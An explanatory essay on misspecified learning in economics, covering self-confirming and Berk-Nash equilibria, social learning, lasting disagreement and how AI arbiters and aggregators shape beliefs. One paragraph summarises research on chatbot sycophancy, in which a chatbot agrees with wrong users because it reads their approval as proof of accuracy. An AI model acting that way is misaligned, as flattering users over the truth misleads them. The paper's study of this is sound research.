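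Economists call Karl's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. His action is best given his beliefs, and his beliefs match everything he observes, but they are wrong about what he would observe if he acted differently. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this can also happen without a misspecified model. If Karl had merely thought it unlikely that B was better, he might still have stayed on A and never found out.

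In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo introduced a broader concept, the Berk-Nash equilibrium, for learners whose beliefs may not match even what they do observe. An action a is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ such that

- a gives the highest expected payoff under μ, and
- μ gives positive probability only to hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is smallest for the evidence that a produces.

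The definition extends to a mixture of actions by averaging the divergence across actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. If a Bayesian learner's actions converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

*Self-confirming equilibrium* is stricter than Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a Berk-Nash equilibrium can rest on hypotheses that its own evidence refutes, since the second condition requires only the best available fit. Someone who holds such hypotheses could discover the error simply by checking forecasts against results. Karl could not, because his forecasts for A are right. To discover his error, he would have to try B and be willing to question the ten-point gap.

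A learner's actions need not converge. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge £2 or £10. Average sales are 34 at £2 and 2 at £10, so the low price brings in £68 and the high price £20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines it considers don't include the true one. After a long spell at £2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in £100, so the monopolist raises the price. A long spell at £10 would make the low price look better again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges £10 one time in 36. The monopolist never settles on one price, but if the share of time it spends at each price converges, it converges to this mixture.

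### Which equilibria can last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, asked which Berk-Nash equilibria a learner can end up in. In one of their examples, customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from £3 to £7, but the seller believes they are spread evenly either from £0 to £8 or from £2 to £10. At a price of £5, half the customers buy, while the two hypotheses predict 37.5% and 62.5%, so they fit the data equally well, as 0.25 and 0.75 did for the fair coin.

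If the higher range were right, £5 would be the best price, so £5 is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the only one. But the seller can't keep charging £5, because its confidence would swing between the two ranges until a run of customers who didn't buy made it nearly certain of the lower range, under which £4 is better.

Fudenberg and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. An equilibrium is *uniform* if its action is a best choice under every best-fitting hypothesis, counting hypotheses that predict the same results for that action as one. They prove that only uniform Berk-Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes, however patient the learner is. An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the single best choice under every belief confined to the best-fitting hypotheses. These are exactly the equilibria where the learner ends up taking the action forever with a probability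 as near to one as desired, provided the initial beliefs are concentrated closely enough around the best-fitting hypotheses. Karl's use of treatment A is uniformly strict.

A learner's initial beliefs can determine whether it learns the truth. In another of their examples, a central bank chooses between a floating exchange rate and a peg to the dollar. It knows that speculators will not attack a floating currency, and thinks they would attack a pegged one with a probability of either 10% or 90%. The true figure is 10%, and with the payoffs in the example, the peg would be worth more than twice as much as floating. A bank that starts out sure enough of 90% will float its currency forever, because floating produces no evidence about attacks on a peg. A bank that starts out sure of 10% will peg, and one that is unsure may try the peg and learn.

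### Wrong models of other people

People also learn from what others do, which requires some idea of what those others know and want. Suppose a hundred people guess in turn whether a coin is the heads-coin or the tails-coin from the earlier examples. Each sees one private flip and all the earlier guesses, and anyone left at even odds follows their own flip. If the first two guesses agree, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favor of that guess. The third person's own flip can shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so they copy the first two, and so does everyone after them. If the first two disagree, their guesses cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd copies a wrong guess about 31% of the time.

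People who understand the copying know that the crowd's agreement rests on two flips, so they keep the odds at 2.25 to 1, and three public flips the other way would change their minds. If everyone instead assumes that each earlier guess reflects a separate flip, and the copying began with the first pair, the hundredth person counts 99 flips and puts the odds above 10¹⁷ to 1. Changing this person's mind would take 100 more public flips against the crowd's guess than for it.

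Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, built a general framework for such cases. People act one after another, there are two possible states of the world, and everyone may misread signals, other people's choices or both. To find the possible long-run outcomes, Bohren and Hauser examine how beliefs move when everyone is already nearly certain of one state. The group can settle on that state if its log-odds then rise on average, but not if they fall. A group may therefore learn the truth, settle on an error, do either depending on early signals, or cycle forever.

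Beliefs can cycle when people overestimate how much others copy. Once the group is nearly certain of one state, these people expect almost everyone to choose accordingly, and they treat those choices as copies that carry little information. They then see more contrary choices than they expected, and each seems to come from someone with independent evidence, so their confidence falls.

The effect of a bias can depend on whether people learn alone or from each other. In Bohren and Hauser's model, someone who overreacts or underreacts to signals still learns the truth from signals alone. When people also learn from one another's choices, severe overreaction makes beliefs cycle, and severe underreaction can lead the group to the wrong conclusion. A group whose members vary widely in how far they overlook copying learns the truth under a wider range of conditions than a group whose members all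 have the same bias. But people whose models differ enough may disagree forever, each growing certain of a different state while watching the others' choices.

Bohren and Hauser prove that people whose models are all close enough to correct will learn the truth with probability one, even if their models differ. But *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) shows that small mistakes at every step do add up over an endless sequence when learning is slow, meaning that new evidence becomes less and less informative as people grow confident.

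Suppose, for illustration, that a misreading pushes the log-odds the wrong way by 0.001 per observation. This makes almost no difference when each flip adds 0.081 toward the truth on average. But if people rely more on the crowd as they grow confident, their choices reveal less of what they privately know. Once each new choice adds only 0.0005, the misreading outweighs it and confidence in the truth begins to fall. With a smaller misreading, the group gets closer to certainty first, but its confidence still falls eventually.

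Frick and colleagues apply this to people who judge a new product's safety by whether others use it. If they underestimate other people's tolerance for risk even slightly, they take each purchase as slightly too strong a sign of safety. In the long run they become confident that the product has the highest possible level of safety, whatever its actual level. In a second example, someone tends to read feedback about their own ability slightly too favourably. If getting feedback takes even a little money or effort, they end up drastically overconfident.

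The two results are compatible because Bohren and Hauser's applies where learning isn't slow. If more people acted on an AI's answer rather than on what they had seen themselves, their choices would reveal less private information, and society would move closer to the fragile case, where learning is slow.

### How a wrong model survives a rival

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a learner who, unlike those discussed so far, considers replacing the model. This learner updates within one model at a time but also tracks a rival, and compares the two by their Bayes factor, the probability of all the evidence so far under the rival divided by its probability under the current model. The learner switches when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and can switch back if the Bayes factor in favour of the old model later exceeds α. Ba says that a model *persists*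 against a rival if there is a positive probability that the learner eventually stays with it for good.

In Ba's leading example, an artist's sales equal (effort + talent) × demand, plus random noise. Talent is 1 and demand is 2. The artist can choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and 1 is best given the costs of effort. The artist has a fixed opinion about talent and estimates demand from sales.

An overconfident artist thinks their talent is 2 when it is 1. With an effort of 1, sales average (1 + 1) × 2 = 4, but the artist expects sales to be three times demand and so estimates demand at 4/3. At that level of demand, effort doesn't seem worthwhile. With no effort, sales average 2, the artist estimates demand at 1, and effort looks even less worthwhile. The belief now fits average sales, because (0 + 2) × 1 equals (0 + 1) × 2. The artist is in a self-confirming equilibrium, and the correct model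 would not predict the sales any better.

An underconfident artist who thinks that talent is 0 instead alternates between two levels of effort. An effort of 1 leads the artist to estimate demand at 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. An effort of 2 then lowers the estimate to 3, which makes an effort of 1 look best again. With talent fixed at 0, no single level of demand explains the sales at both levels of effort, but the correct model explains them all. Its Bayes factor therefore keeps growing, and the artist eventually adopts it, however high the threshold.

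Ba proves that this pattern is general. For at least some prior, a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only that model can settle into. Persisting against every slightly different rival is just as hard, because a learner can always switch from a model that fits imperfectly to a version of it with predictions a little closer to the truth. If the learner considers only rivals of the same kind, such as other straight lines, a wrong model can persist with a worse fit.

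Whether a wrong model persists also depends on the prior. Suppose the overconfident artist exerts no effort, and the artist's model gives a prior probability of π to demand being 1. That hypothesis predicts the sales as well as the truth does, so the evidence is at least π times as probable under the artist's model as under the true one. The Bayes factor in favour of the true model can therefore never exceed 1/π. With a threshold α of 20, any π above 5% prevents a switch. Ba shows that, in general, a model persists against all rivals only if the prior gives its self-confirming beliefs a probability above 1/α.

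A simple false model can therefore be harder to abandon than a complicated true one. A correct model with many parameters may give the right combination of values a prior of only 1%, so a chance run of evidence can lead the learner to drop it for a cruder model with a more concentrated prior. Lowering the threshold for switching makes it easier to leave a wrong model, but also easier to leave a correct one by accident. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Ba finds that even the true model may not persist if the number of rivals is unlimited, because some rival can always fit the noise better. In the same version's example of investors, extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and never learn that they are wrong, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually discover their error.

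Other economists compare models by the results of acting on them rather than by fit. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?*, each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. A wrong model can then persist against a rival that fits the evidence better but leads to worse decisions, as 0.8 would have done in Ruth's bet, so success is an imperfect guide to whether a model is true. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to situations where people's payoffs depend on one another's behaviour.

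### Algorithms with wrong models

Karl's problem and the central bank's arise because neither tries the alternative, so an obvious remedy is to experiment. Many online systems do this with Thompson sampling. In each round, the algorithm draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This works well when the true process is among the hypotheses. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what happens when it isn't.

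One of their applications is a seller learning about demand. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, the seller chooses between a price of £6 and a price of £4 and considers two hypotheses. Both assume that each £1 increase in price loses the seller one sale. The true loss is half a sale in one possible market and two sales in another.

| | Average sales at £6 | Average sales at £4 | Price with more revenue |
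|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand hypothesis | 6 | 8 | £6 |
| Low-demand hypothesis | 2 | 4 | £4 |
| True market, less price-sensitive | 4.5 | 5.5 | £6 |
| True market, more price-sensitive | 3 | 7 | £4 |

In the less sensitive market, a price of £6 brings sales of 4.5, which is closer to what the high-demand hypothesis predicts, and £6 would be the best price if that hypothesis were true. A price of £4 brings sales of 5.5, which is closer to the low-demand prediction, and £4 would be the best price if demand were low. Each price therefore produces evidence for the hypothesis that favours charging it. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming regime and prove that the algorithm becomes certain of one hypothesis, with chance in the early rounds determining which. It then stops experimenting, because it experiments only while it is uncertain. If the seller in this example starts with even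 odds on the two hypotheses, there is a 50% chance of charging £4 forever and earning £5 less revenue per round than at £6.

In the more sensitive market, £6 brings sales of 3, which favours the low-demand hypothesis, and £4 brings sales of 7, which favours the high-demand one. Whenever the algorithm considers one hypothesis more likely, it sets the price that produces evidence against that hypothesis. In this self-defeating regime the posterior never converges, but the share of time it spends at each level of confidence settles to a fixed value. The seller in the example charges each price half the time.

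If one hypothesis fits better at both prices, the algorithm converges to it, but that hypothesis may still lead the seller to charge the wrong price. With true sales of 5.5 at £6 and 8.5 at £4, the algorithm converges to the high-demand hypothesis and the seller charges £6, although £4 would bring in slightly more.

Dai and colleagues find that these regimes depend mainly on how the hypotheses misfit the market, rather than on the exact rule for choosing actions. When there are many roughly symmetric hypotheses, the algorithm is less likely to keep moving among all of them forever, and tends to end up with one or a small group. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that learns what people want from their reactions to what it has shown them.

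Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use Berk-Nash equilibrium to explain sycophancy in chatbots. They model a chatbot as a learner that cannot tell approval from accuracy. When it agrees with a user who is wrong and the user approves, it treats the approval as evidence that the answer was good, which makes it more inclined to agree again. Depending on the rewards, the chatbot in the model either settles into sycophancy or alternates between agreeing and correcting. The paper reports that language models from six families behaved as predicted in experiments. These results support the theory as a description of behaviour, but they don't establish that chatbots hold beliefs of this form, since another mechanism might produce the same pattern. If the theory is right, larger rewards for honesty may not be enough, and developers would also have to change which hypotheses the system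 can represent.

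## Theorems on reading the same evidence differently, and what a shared frame changes

Two people who rule out nothing, see all the same evidence and update correctly can still disagree forever if they are unsure what the evidence means. Learners with misspecified models, by contrast, go wrong because they rule out the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of an economist who believes that peer effects are small and is therefore more likely to doubt the data or the method behind an estimate that they are large. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2024), in *Sharing models to interpret data*, trace many disagreements to people's interpretive frameworks rather than their data.

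Suppose Ruth and Karl want to know whether a food additive is safe (A) or harmful (B). Studies come out one at a time, and each reports either no harm (a) or harm (b). In the standard version, both know that 70% of studies report no harm if the additive is safe and 30% do if it is harmful, so both eventually learn the truth. Now suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the studies point the wrong way, with 30% reporting no harm if the additive is safe and 70% if it is harmful.

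After thousands of studies, 70% have reported a. Either the additive is safe and the studies point the right way, or it is harmful and they point the wrong way. Ruth and Karl consider the right way nine times as likely, so the whole record multiplies their odds for A by nine, and another million studies in the same proportion would add nothing. If Ruth started at 50% she ends at 90%, and if Karl started at 10% he ends at 50%. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the paper, mention a case of this kind. The general rule is

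final odds for A = prior odds for A × f_A(ρ) ÷ f_B(ρ)

where ρ is the long-run share of a-reports, and f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ) are the probability densities that the learner gave to that share in advance, under A and under B. Sampling error disappears in the long run, but the learner's initial opinions about the studies don't.

The same evidence can even move people's beliefs apart. If Ruth and Karl had both started at 50%, and Karl had thought it 90% likely that the studies pointed the wrong way, Ruth would have ended at 90% and Karl at 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if two people's likelihood ratios differ by at least some minimum at every possible share, there are starting beliefs from which their disagreement is certain to grow. They suggest that people who believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction read contrary reports from inspectors and journalists this way, treating them as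 biased.

### Why the merging theorem still holds

Ruth and Karl both expect 70% of future studies to report no harm. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees that their forecasts agree, because Ruth and Karl assign probability zero to the same events. But the theorem covers only what they will observe, and they will never directly observe whether the additive is safe. They care about that question, whereas nobody needed to answer the one that the evidence couldn't settle in the earlier example of the two mints.

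Ruth and Karl lack what Acemoglu and colleagues call *full identification*, which holds when no share of a-reports that a learner considers possible under A is also possible under B. The learner doesn't need to know the exact shares. If Ruth and Karl were certain only that more than half of all studies reach the right answer, they would expect to learn the truth and to agree. If they instead give every share positive density under both hypotheses, neither can ever become certain.

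### Doubts that shrink towards zero

A 10% doubt about the direction of the evidence is large. If Ruth and Karl's doubt were one in a million, the record would multiply their odds for A by almost a million, and they would nearly agree. But the main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues shows that small doubts can still cause large disagreements.

In their central example, with numbers added here, Ruth is 99% sure that the share of studies reaching the right answer is within half a percentage point of 70%, and Karl is 99% sure that it is within half a point of 72%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, in which case the studies provide no evidence about the additive. Ruth initially gives A a probability of two thirds, and Karl gives it one third.

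If 70% of studies report a, Ruth multiplies her odds by about 9,900 and becomes almost certain the additive is safe. But 70% falls outside the range Karl expected, so he decides the studies are uninformative and stays at one third. If 72% report a, Karl becomes almost certain and Ruth stays at two thirds. If 60% do, neither probability changes. Whatever share of studies report a, their probabilities end up at least about a third apart.

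The gap remains even if both become surer of their models. Their expected shares could be 70% and 70.02%, with much narrower ranges and a doubt of one in a million. Each would then be even more confident that they would learn the truth and that the other would not. If both started at 50% on the additive, each would expect to end up near certainty with the other still at 50%.

The theorem generalises this to every model in which learners are certain what the signals mean. For any such model, there is a sequence of ever smaller doubts about those meanings along which each learner's confidence in finding the truth tends to one. Each learner's confidence that their beliefs will stay apart by more than some fixed amount also tends to one. Agreement is more fragile than learning because it requires Ruth to be confident that Karl will learn too.

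Not every small doubt has this effect. If Ruth and Karl had expected the same share, with the same range around it, they would have agreed. Oddly, a higher share of favourable studies can also make Ruth less confident, since 70% convinces her and 90% doesn't. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this with the case of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would be a good reason to promote someone, but 2,000 would make the president doubt the claim about the journal. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that agreement can fail even when more a-reports never lower anyone's confidence in A, though then it need not fail on nearly every sequence.

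### Thin tails and fat tails

Whether a small doubt matters depends on how learners respond to a share of reports they didn't expect. Suppose Ruth expects 90% of studies to be right, Karl expects 60%, and 90% of the studies report a. This surprises Karl under either hypothesis, because the share is 30 points above what he expected if the additive is safe (60%) and 50 points above what he expected if it is harmful (40%). How strongly the result favours A for him depends on the tails of his prior, meaning how fast its density falls with distance from the expected value.

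If Karl's prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the density 30 points from its center is about 3,000 times the density 50 points away. If he were surer of his model and the standard deviation were five points, the ratio would be more than ten trillion. So as Karl's doubt shrinks, the same surprise becomes stronger evidence for A, and he ends up agreeing with Ruth. But if the density falls as the inverse square of the distance, the ratio is (50/30)² ≈ 2.8 however small his doubt is. Starting from 50%, Karl's confidence in A reaches only 74%, while Ruth is nearly certain.

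Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this contrast holds generally for doubts of this form. When learners expect different shares, they still reach agreement as the doubt vanishes if the tails are exponential, as in the normal and exponential distributions, but not if the tails are polynomial, as in the Pareto and t-distributions. The t-distribution arises when someone assumes a normal distribution but isn't sure how wide it is. People who question their own margins of error are therefore the ones who may fail to agree, because they use the evidence to judge their model as well as the additive.

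### Agreement that does not last

Beliefs can move closer together for a long time before they diverge. A few dozen studies may show only that most of them report a, which Ruth and Karl interpret in much the same way. Their interpretations differ only once the record is long enough to distinguish 70% from 72%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubts are small enough, the two learners will stay arbitrarily close for an arbitrarily long time before their beliefs diverge.

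The paper calculates the expected disagreement in the central example for starting beliefs of two thirds and one third. The disagreement falls at first, but even when the learners know the shares to about three decimal places, it begins to rise rapidly after only about 30 observations. It eventually approaches 5/9, well above the initial gap of 1/3. Ruth thinks A is two thirds likely to be true, in which case she expects to end up two thirds away from Karl. Otherwise she expects to end up one third away, so her expected gap is 5/9. A study that followed people through 20 pieces of evidence might find them converging and miss the later rise in disagreement.

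Expecting to disagree also changes what people do. Suppose Karl owns a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and would sell it for 33p. If Ruth thought the evidence would convince them both, she would buy now, because the price would later move to £1 or to nothing. In the central example, she expects to learn the answer while Karl still values the ticket at 33p. She therefore waits, because a two-thirds chance of making 67p later gives her an expected profit of 44p, compared with 33p if she buys now.

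### Messages that pass through many hands

Ruth and Karl began with different opinions, but *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that identification can fail for people who share a prior and have no false beliefs. In the paper's model, each original source receives an independent signal, which a chain of people passes on to the learner. At each step, the message may flip between favourable and unfavourable.

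Suppose each step flips a message 10% of the time in either direction. After ten steps, 55.4% of the messages that arrive are favourable if the additive is safe, and 44.6% if it is harmful. The difference is (1 − 0.1 − 0.1)¹⁰, or about 0.107. A learner who knows the flip rates can still find the truth by listening to enough chains, but each extra step multiplies the number of chains needed by about 1.6, even if no messages get lost.

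A learner who is slightly unsure of the rates at which messages flip can't tell whether the additive is harmful. The share of favourable messages would also be 55.4% if the additive were harmful and messages flipped from unfavourable to favourable 12.4% of the time and from favourable to unfavourable 7.6% of the time. Even after hearing from infinitely many sources, the learner couldn't tell these explanations apart. Jackson and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates always prevents full learning, and that the amount learned shrinks to nothing as the chains lengthen. People at different distances from the sources also end up with different beliefs.

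Jackson and colleagues identify two possible remedies, removing the noise or teaching people how much of it there is. An AI could shorten these chains of messages by reading the original studies, but it would lengthen them by summarising other summaries. If a single AI relayed most of the messages, its errors would be correlated across chains, which Jackson and colleagues expect to make learning harder.

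### When an arbiter gives everyone the same frame

A truth arbiter could end Ruth and Karl's disagreement by telling them both how to read the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under full identification, learners who consider the same shares possible under each hypothesis will expect to agree. This result doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the truth, because the paper defines learning and agreement by what the learners themselves expect.

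The following example is invented. An AI arbiter reads each study and rules that it supports either A or B. Readers see only the rulings and believe that each has a 90% chance of being right, but the arbiter rules for A seven times in ten regardless of the truth. A typical run of ten rulings has seven for A and three for B. Each ruling for A multiplies a reader's odds on A by nine, and each ruling for B divides them by nine. A reader who starts at even odds therefore ends at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, for A. Karl, who starts at 10%, reaches 729 to 1. He and Ruth now agree that the additive is safe, but the arbiter's bias would have led them to agree just as firmly if it were harmful.

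These readers expected 90% of the rulings to favour one side and saw only 70%. They grew more confident despite the poor fit, as Ruth did when she allowed only 0.3 and 0.8 as possible values for her coin.

Suppose a reader assigns a 1% probability to the rulings being uninformative in exactly this way, and splits the other 99% equally between "reliable, and A" and "reliable, and B". The table assumes that exactly seven in ten rulings favour A.

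| Rulings seen | Odds for A if the reader never doubts the arbiter | Probability of A if the reader keeps a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,561 to 1 | 96% |
| 20 | 43 million to 1 | 85% |
| 30 | 280 billion to 1 | 67% |
| 50 | 10¹⁹ to 1 | 51% |

The doubter is nearly as confident as everyone else at first. But each ruling multiplies the odds of "uninformative" against "reliable, and A" by about 1.17 on average, so the two become equally likely after about 25 rulings. The doubter's confidence then falls back towards 50%, which removes the false certainty but leaves the doubter no better informed about the additive. A doubt of one in a million would have the same effect after about 85 rulings. The doubt needn't be accurate either. A reader who saw a 1% chance that the arbiter was tossing a fair coin would reach the same point after about 55 rulings, because even a fair coin fits the rulings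 better than the official frame does.

Doubting the arbiter does not protect readers if its bias matches what they expect from an honest one. If it rules for A nine times in ten whatever the truth, the record looks exactly as it would if the arbiter were reliable and the additive safe, and the doubter ends at 99% for A. Readers could still expose this arbiter by asking it about substances already known to be harmful. Two or three such cases would typically make the possibility to which the doubter gave 1% as probable as "reliable". For the arbiter that favours A seven times in ten, it would take about four. Substances known to be safe would not help expose the first arbiter, since it is right about them as often as a reliable one.

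*Learning about informativeness* (2024) studies people who act one after another without knowing whether the source of their signals is informative. They eventually learn the answer if and only if an uninformative source would keep their actions switching forever. With normally distributed signals, this requires the uninformative signals to vary more widely than the informative ones. If people would settle on one action even with an uninformative source, their agreement does not prove that the source is informative.

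People also pick up frames from one another without an arbiter. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, assume that people adopt whichever interpretation in their network best explains the data, given their prior beliefs. In many networks, this leaves their beliefs closer to their priors than before the exchange, plausibly because an interpretation fits well when it makes the data look like what the person already expected. Sharing interpretations can therefore preserve disagreement that imposing one interpretation on everybody would remove.

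### Judging a new advisor by familiar ones

An interpretive frame includes beliefs about which sources are biased. He, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions*, model a decision maker who has fixed, wrong beliefs about familiar sources and uses those sources to judge new ones. On each issue, a source reports the truth plus its own constant bias and some random error. The decision maker's long-run beliefs are the best-fitting ones, as in Berk's theorem. In the simplest version, the decision maker misjudges the bias of every new source by the same amount:

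error = Σ νᵢΔᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ νᵢ)

The sums cover only the familiar sources. Δᵢ is the bias the decision maker attributes to source i minus its true bias, and νᵢ is the source's precision, which is higher when its random errors are small compared with how much the truth varies between issues.

Suppose a voter grew up with two news outlets that each lean one point to the right, and believes both are neutral. Each outlet has a precision of 1. The voter's best explanation for the outlets' steady lean is that the truth has been, on average, two thirds of a point to the right. An unbiased new source then seems to lean two thirds of a point to the left, an error of −2/3, and the voter's views end up two thirds of a point too far right.

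Adding new sources doesn't reduce the error, because the formula contains only the familiar ones. The voter could consult a thousand unbiased new sources, including AI advisors, and misjudge them all equally. If the familiar outlets became twice as precise, the error would grow to 0.8, because the voter would rely on them more. Correcting the voter's belief about one outlet would halve the original error to a third of a point. But if the voter had misjudged two outlets in opposite directions and the errors had cancelled, correcting only one would create an error. The harm is smaller when the voter must also estimate how noisy the sources are, because the poor fit makes them look noisier than they are and the voter relies on them less.

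He and colleagues also apply the model to a company that studies consumers by querying a large language model. The company holds a fixed, mistaken belief about how the developer's fine-tuning shifts the answers. Writing more prompts or adding in-house research may leave the company's error unchanged, and gathering more answers or making them more accurate may increase it.

The model also implies that people can disagree permanently about whether an AI advisor is biased. If Ruth grew up with the two right-leaning outlets and Karl with two that lean equally far left, and both think their own are neutral, an unbiased advisor will seem left-leaning to Ruth and right-leaning to Karl. More answers from the advisor will only make each of them surer.

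## Models and usage data on AI that learns from the people it advises

The AI advisors in the last section had biases that stayed the same whatever their users believed. But chatbots learn partly from what people write, and people increasingly write what chatbots have told them. Two recent models describe how this feedback loop affects a society's beliefs in the long run. Both build on older work about people who learn from one another.

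### Averaging and copying before AI

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of a group exchanging opinions. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the group's current estimates. If T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and p(t) lists everyone's estimates at time t, then

p(t + 1) = T p(t).

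Suppose Ruth and Karl want to know how many patients in a hundred a drug cures. Ruth starts at 40 and Karl at 80. Each round, Ruth gives 90% of the weight to her own estimate and 10% to Karl's, while Karl gives 70% to his own and 30% to Ruth's. After one round they are at 44 and 68. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and they eventually agree on 50. If their initial estimates were equally reliable, they should have agreed on 60. Ruth's initial estimate counted three times as much as Karl's because she gave his estimates a third of the weight he gave hers.

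*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) shows that any finite group reaches a consensus in this way if everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and each person gives their own estimate some weight. The consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates, and a person's weight in it is their influence. Someone has a lot of influence if influential people listen to them. Google's PageRank uses the same calculation to rank web pages. When everyone's initial information is equally good, the group does best if everyone has equal influence.

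In 2010 the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that the consensus of a crowd of this kind approaches the truth as the crowd grows, provided that people's initial errors are independent and the influence of even the most influential person shrinks to zero. If one person keeps 10% of the influence however large the crowd becomes, 10% of that person's error stays in the consensus.

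In DeGroot's model, people tell each other their exact estimates. When people see only each other's choices, much of what they know can be lost. In the earlier coin example, the crowd that copied the first two guesses was in an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described such cascades in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. A guess shows only which outcome someone thinks is more likely. If everyone had announced their odds instead, each person could have combined their own flip with all the earlier ones, and the hundredth person would have had a hundred flips to go on rather than two or three.

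### An AI that averages its users' beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to DeGroot's model. Each person receives one unbiased signal about the truth at the start, and nobody receives any evidence after that. The AI learns from a weighted average of people's beliefs, in which person i has a training weight of α_i, and mixes it with its own previous output:

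a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ α_i p_i(t)

People in turn mix the AI's output with what they hear from each other:

p_i(t + 1) = (1 − β_i) Σ T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

Here β_i is how much person i relies on the AI. ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps each round, so the AI updates more slowly when ρ is higher.

Beliefs still reach a consensus. The *learning gap* is the distance between that consensus and the plain average of everyone's initial signals, which is the best estimate anyone could make from those signals. The AI improves learning if it narrows this gap.

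The paper divides society into two "islands", a majority and a minority. People are h times as likely to have a link to a member of their own group as to a member of the other, so a higher h means more segregation. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 10, majority members give 95% of their attention to their own group, and minority members give 83% to theirs. Without an AI, the majority's signals then get 78% of the weight in the consensus, although 67% would match its share of the population.

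The main theorem asks whether any training weights would make the AI helpful across a whole range of segregation levels, however much each group relies on it. It shows that there is a threshold, ρ*. If ρ is above the threshold, a range of training weights achieves this. If ρ is below it, no range does. (The proof assumes that the range of h reaches fairly high values.)

The table applies the paper's formulas to the example above, with an AI that gives every person the same training weight.

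| Reliance on the AI | Majority's weight in the consensus, fast AI (ρ = 0.5) | Majority's weight, slow AI (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Minority almost total, majority almost none | 87% | 77% |
| Majority almost total, minority almost none | 52% | 64% |
| Minority 50%, majority 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Majority 50%, minority 20% | 64% | 66% |

People who rely almost totally on the AI stop passing on what they learned for themselves. If minority members do this, the fast AI soon learns almost entirely from the majority's beliefs and repeats them to the minority. If majority members do it, the minority gets too much weight. No single set of training weights can solve both problems. For the AI to be better than no AI, the majority would need less than 38% of the training weight when only the minority uses the fast AI, but more than 70% when only the majority uses it.

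The slow AI does better because its output stays close to its first reading of people's beliefs, which it took before it had influenced anyone.

In the last two rows, where both groups rely on the AI to a moderate degree, even the fast AI improves on having none. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee a benefit from fast updating without knowing who uses the AI and how much, not that fast updating usually does harm. To guarantee a benefit in this example when h could be anywhere from 5 to 50, the threshold would have to be about 0.984, so the AI could replace less than 2% of its output in each round. For any single, fully known society, the paper proves that some training weights always help, at any speed.

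It is also unclear how long a round lasts, so nobody can yet say whether a chatbot retrained every few months is above or below the threshold. Mossel and Tamuz regard all models of this family as allegories at most.

### Too much weight on one group

The text that AI systems learn from doesn't represent everyone equally. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show that if the majority's training weight is above a threshold, the AI makes learning worse at every level of segregation, and the learning gap widens as segregation increases. The threshold is 80% when the majority is twice the size of the minority.

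Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only within limits. Suppose the majority gets 40% of the training weight, everyone's reliance on the AI is 10%, and ρ is 0.5. The learning gaps below are percentages of the difference between the two groups' average signals.

| Segregation (h) | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 12.9% | 15.6% |

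When the groups mix freely, there is little majority bias to correct, so the AI overcorrects. At moderate segregation, the correction is about right. In a highly segregated society, the groups hear so little from each other that the AI becomes the main link between them, and its tilt towards the minority shifts the consensus the same way. A developer who wanted to correct for a group's underrepresentation would therefore need to know how segregated the society was.

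### One AI or several

Groups also know about different things. For example, hospital staff may know how crowded the hospitals are, and factory workers may know how many jobs are at risk. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare one global AI with two local aggregators, each of which learns about one question from the group with first-hand information. A local aggregator could be a newspaper, a professional body or a specialised AI model. Having local aggregators brings the consensus closer to the truth on both questions than having no aggregator, provided that each group relies on its own aggregator more than the other group does. Replacing them with a single global AI moves the consensus further from the truth on at least one question.

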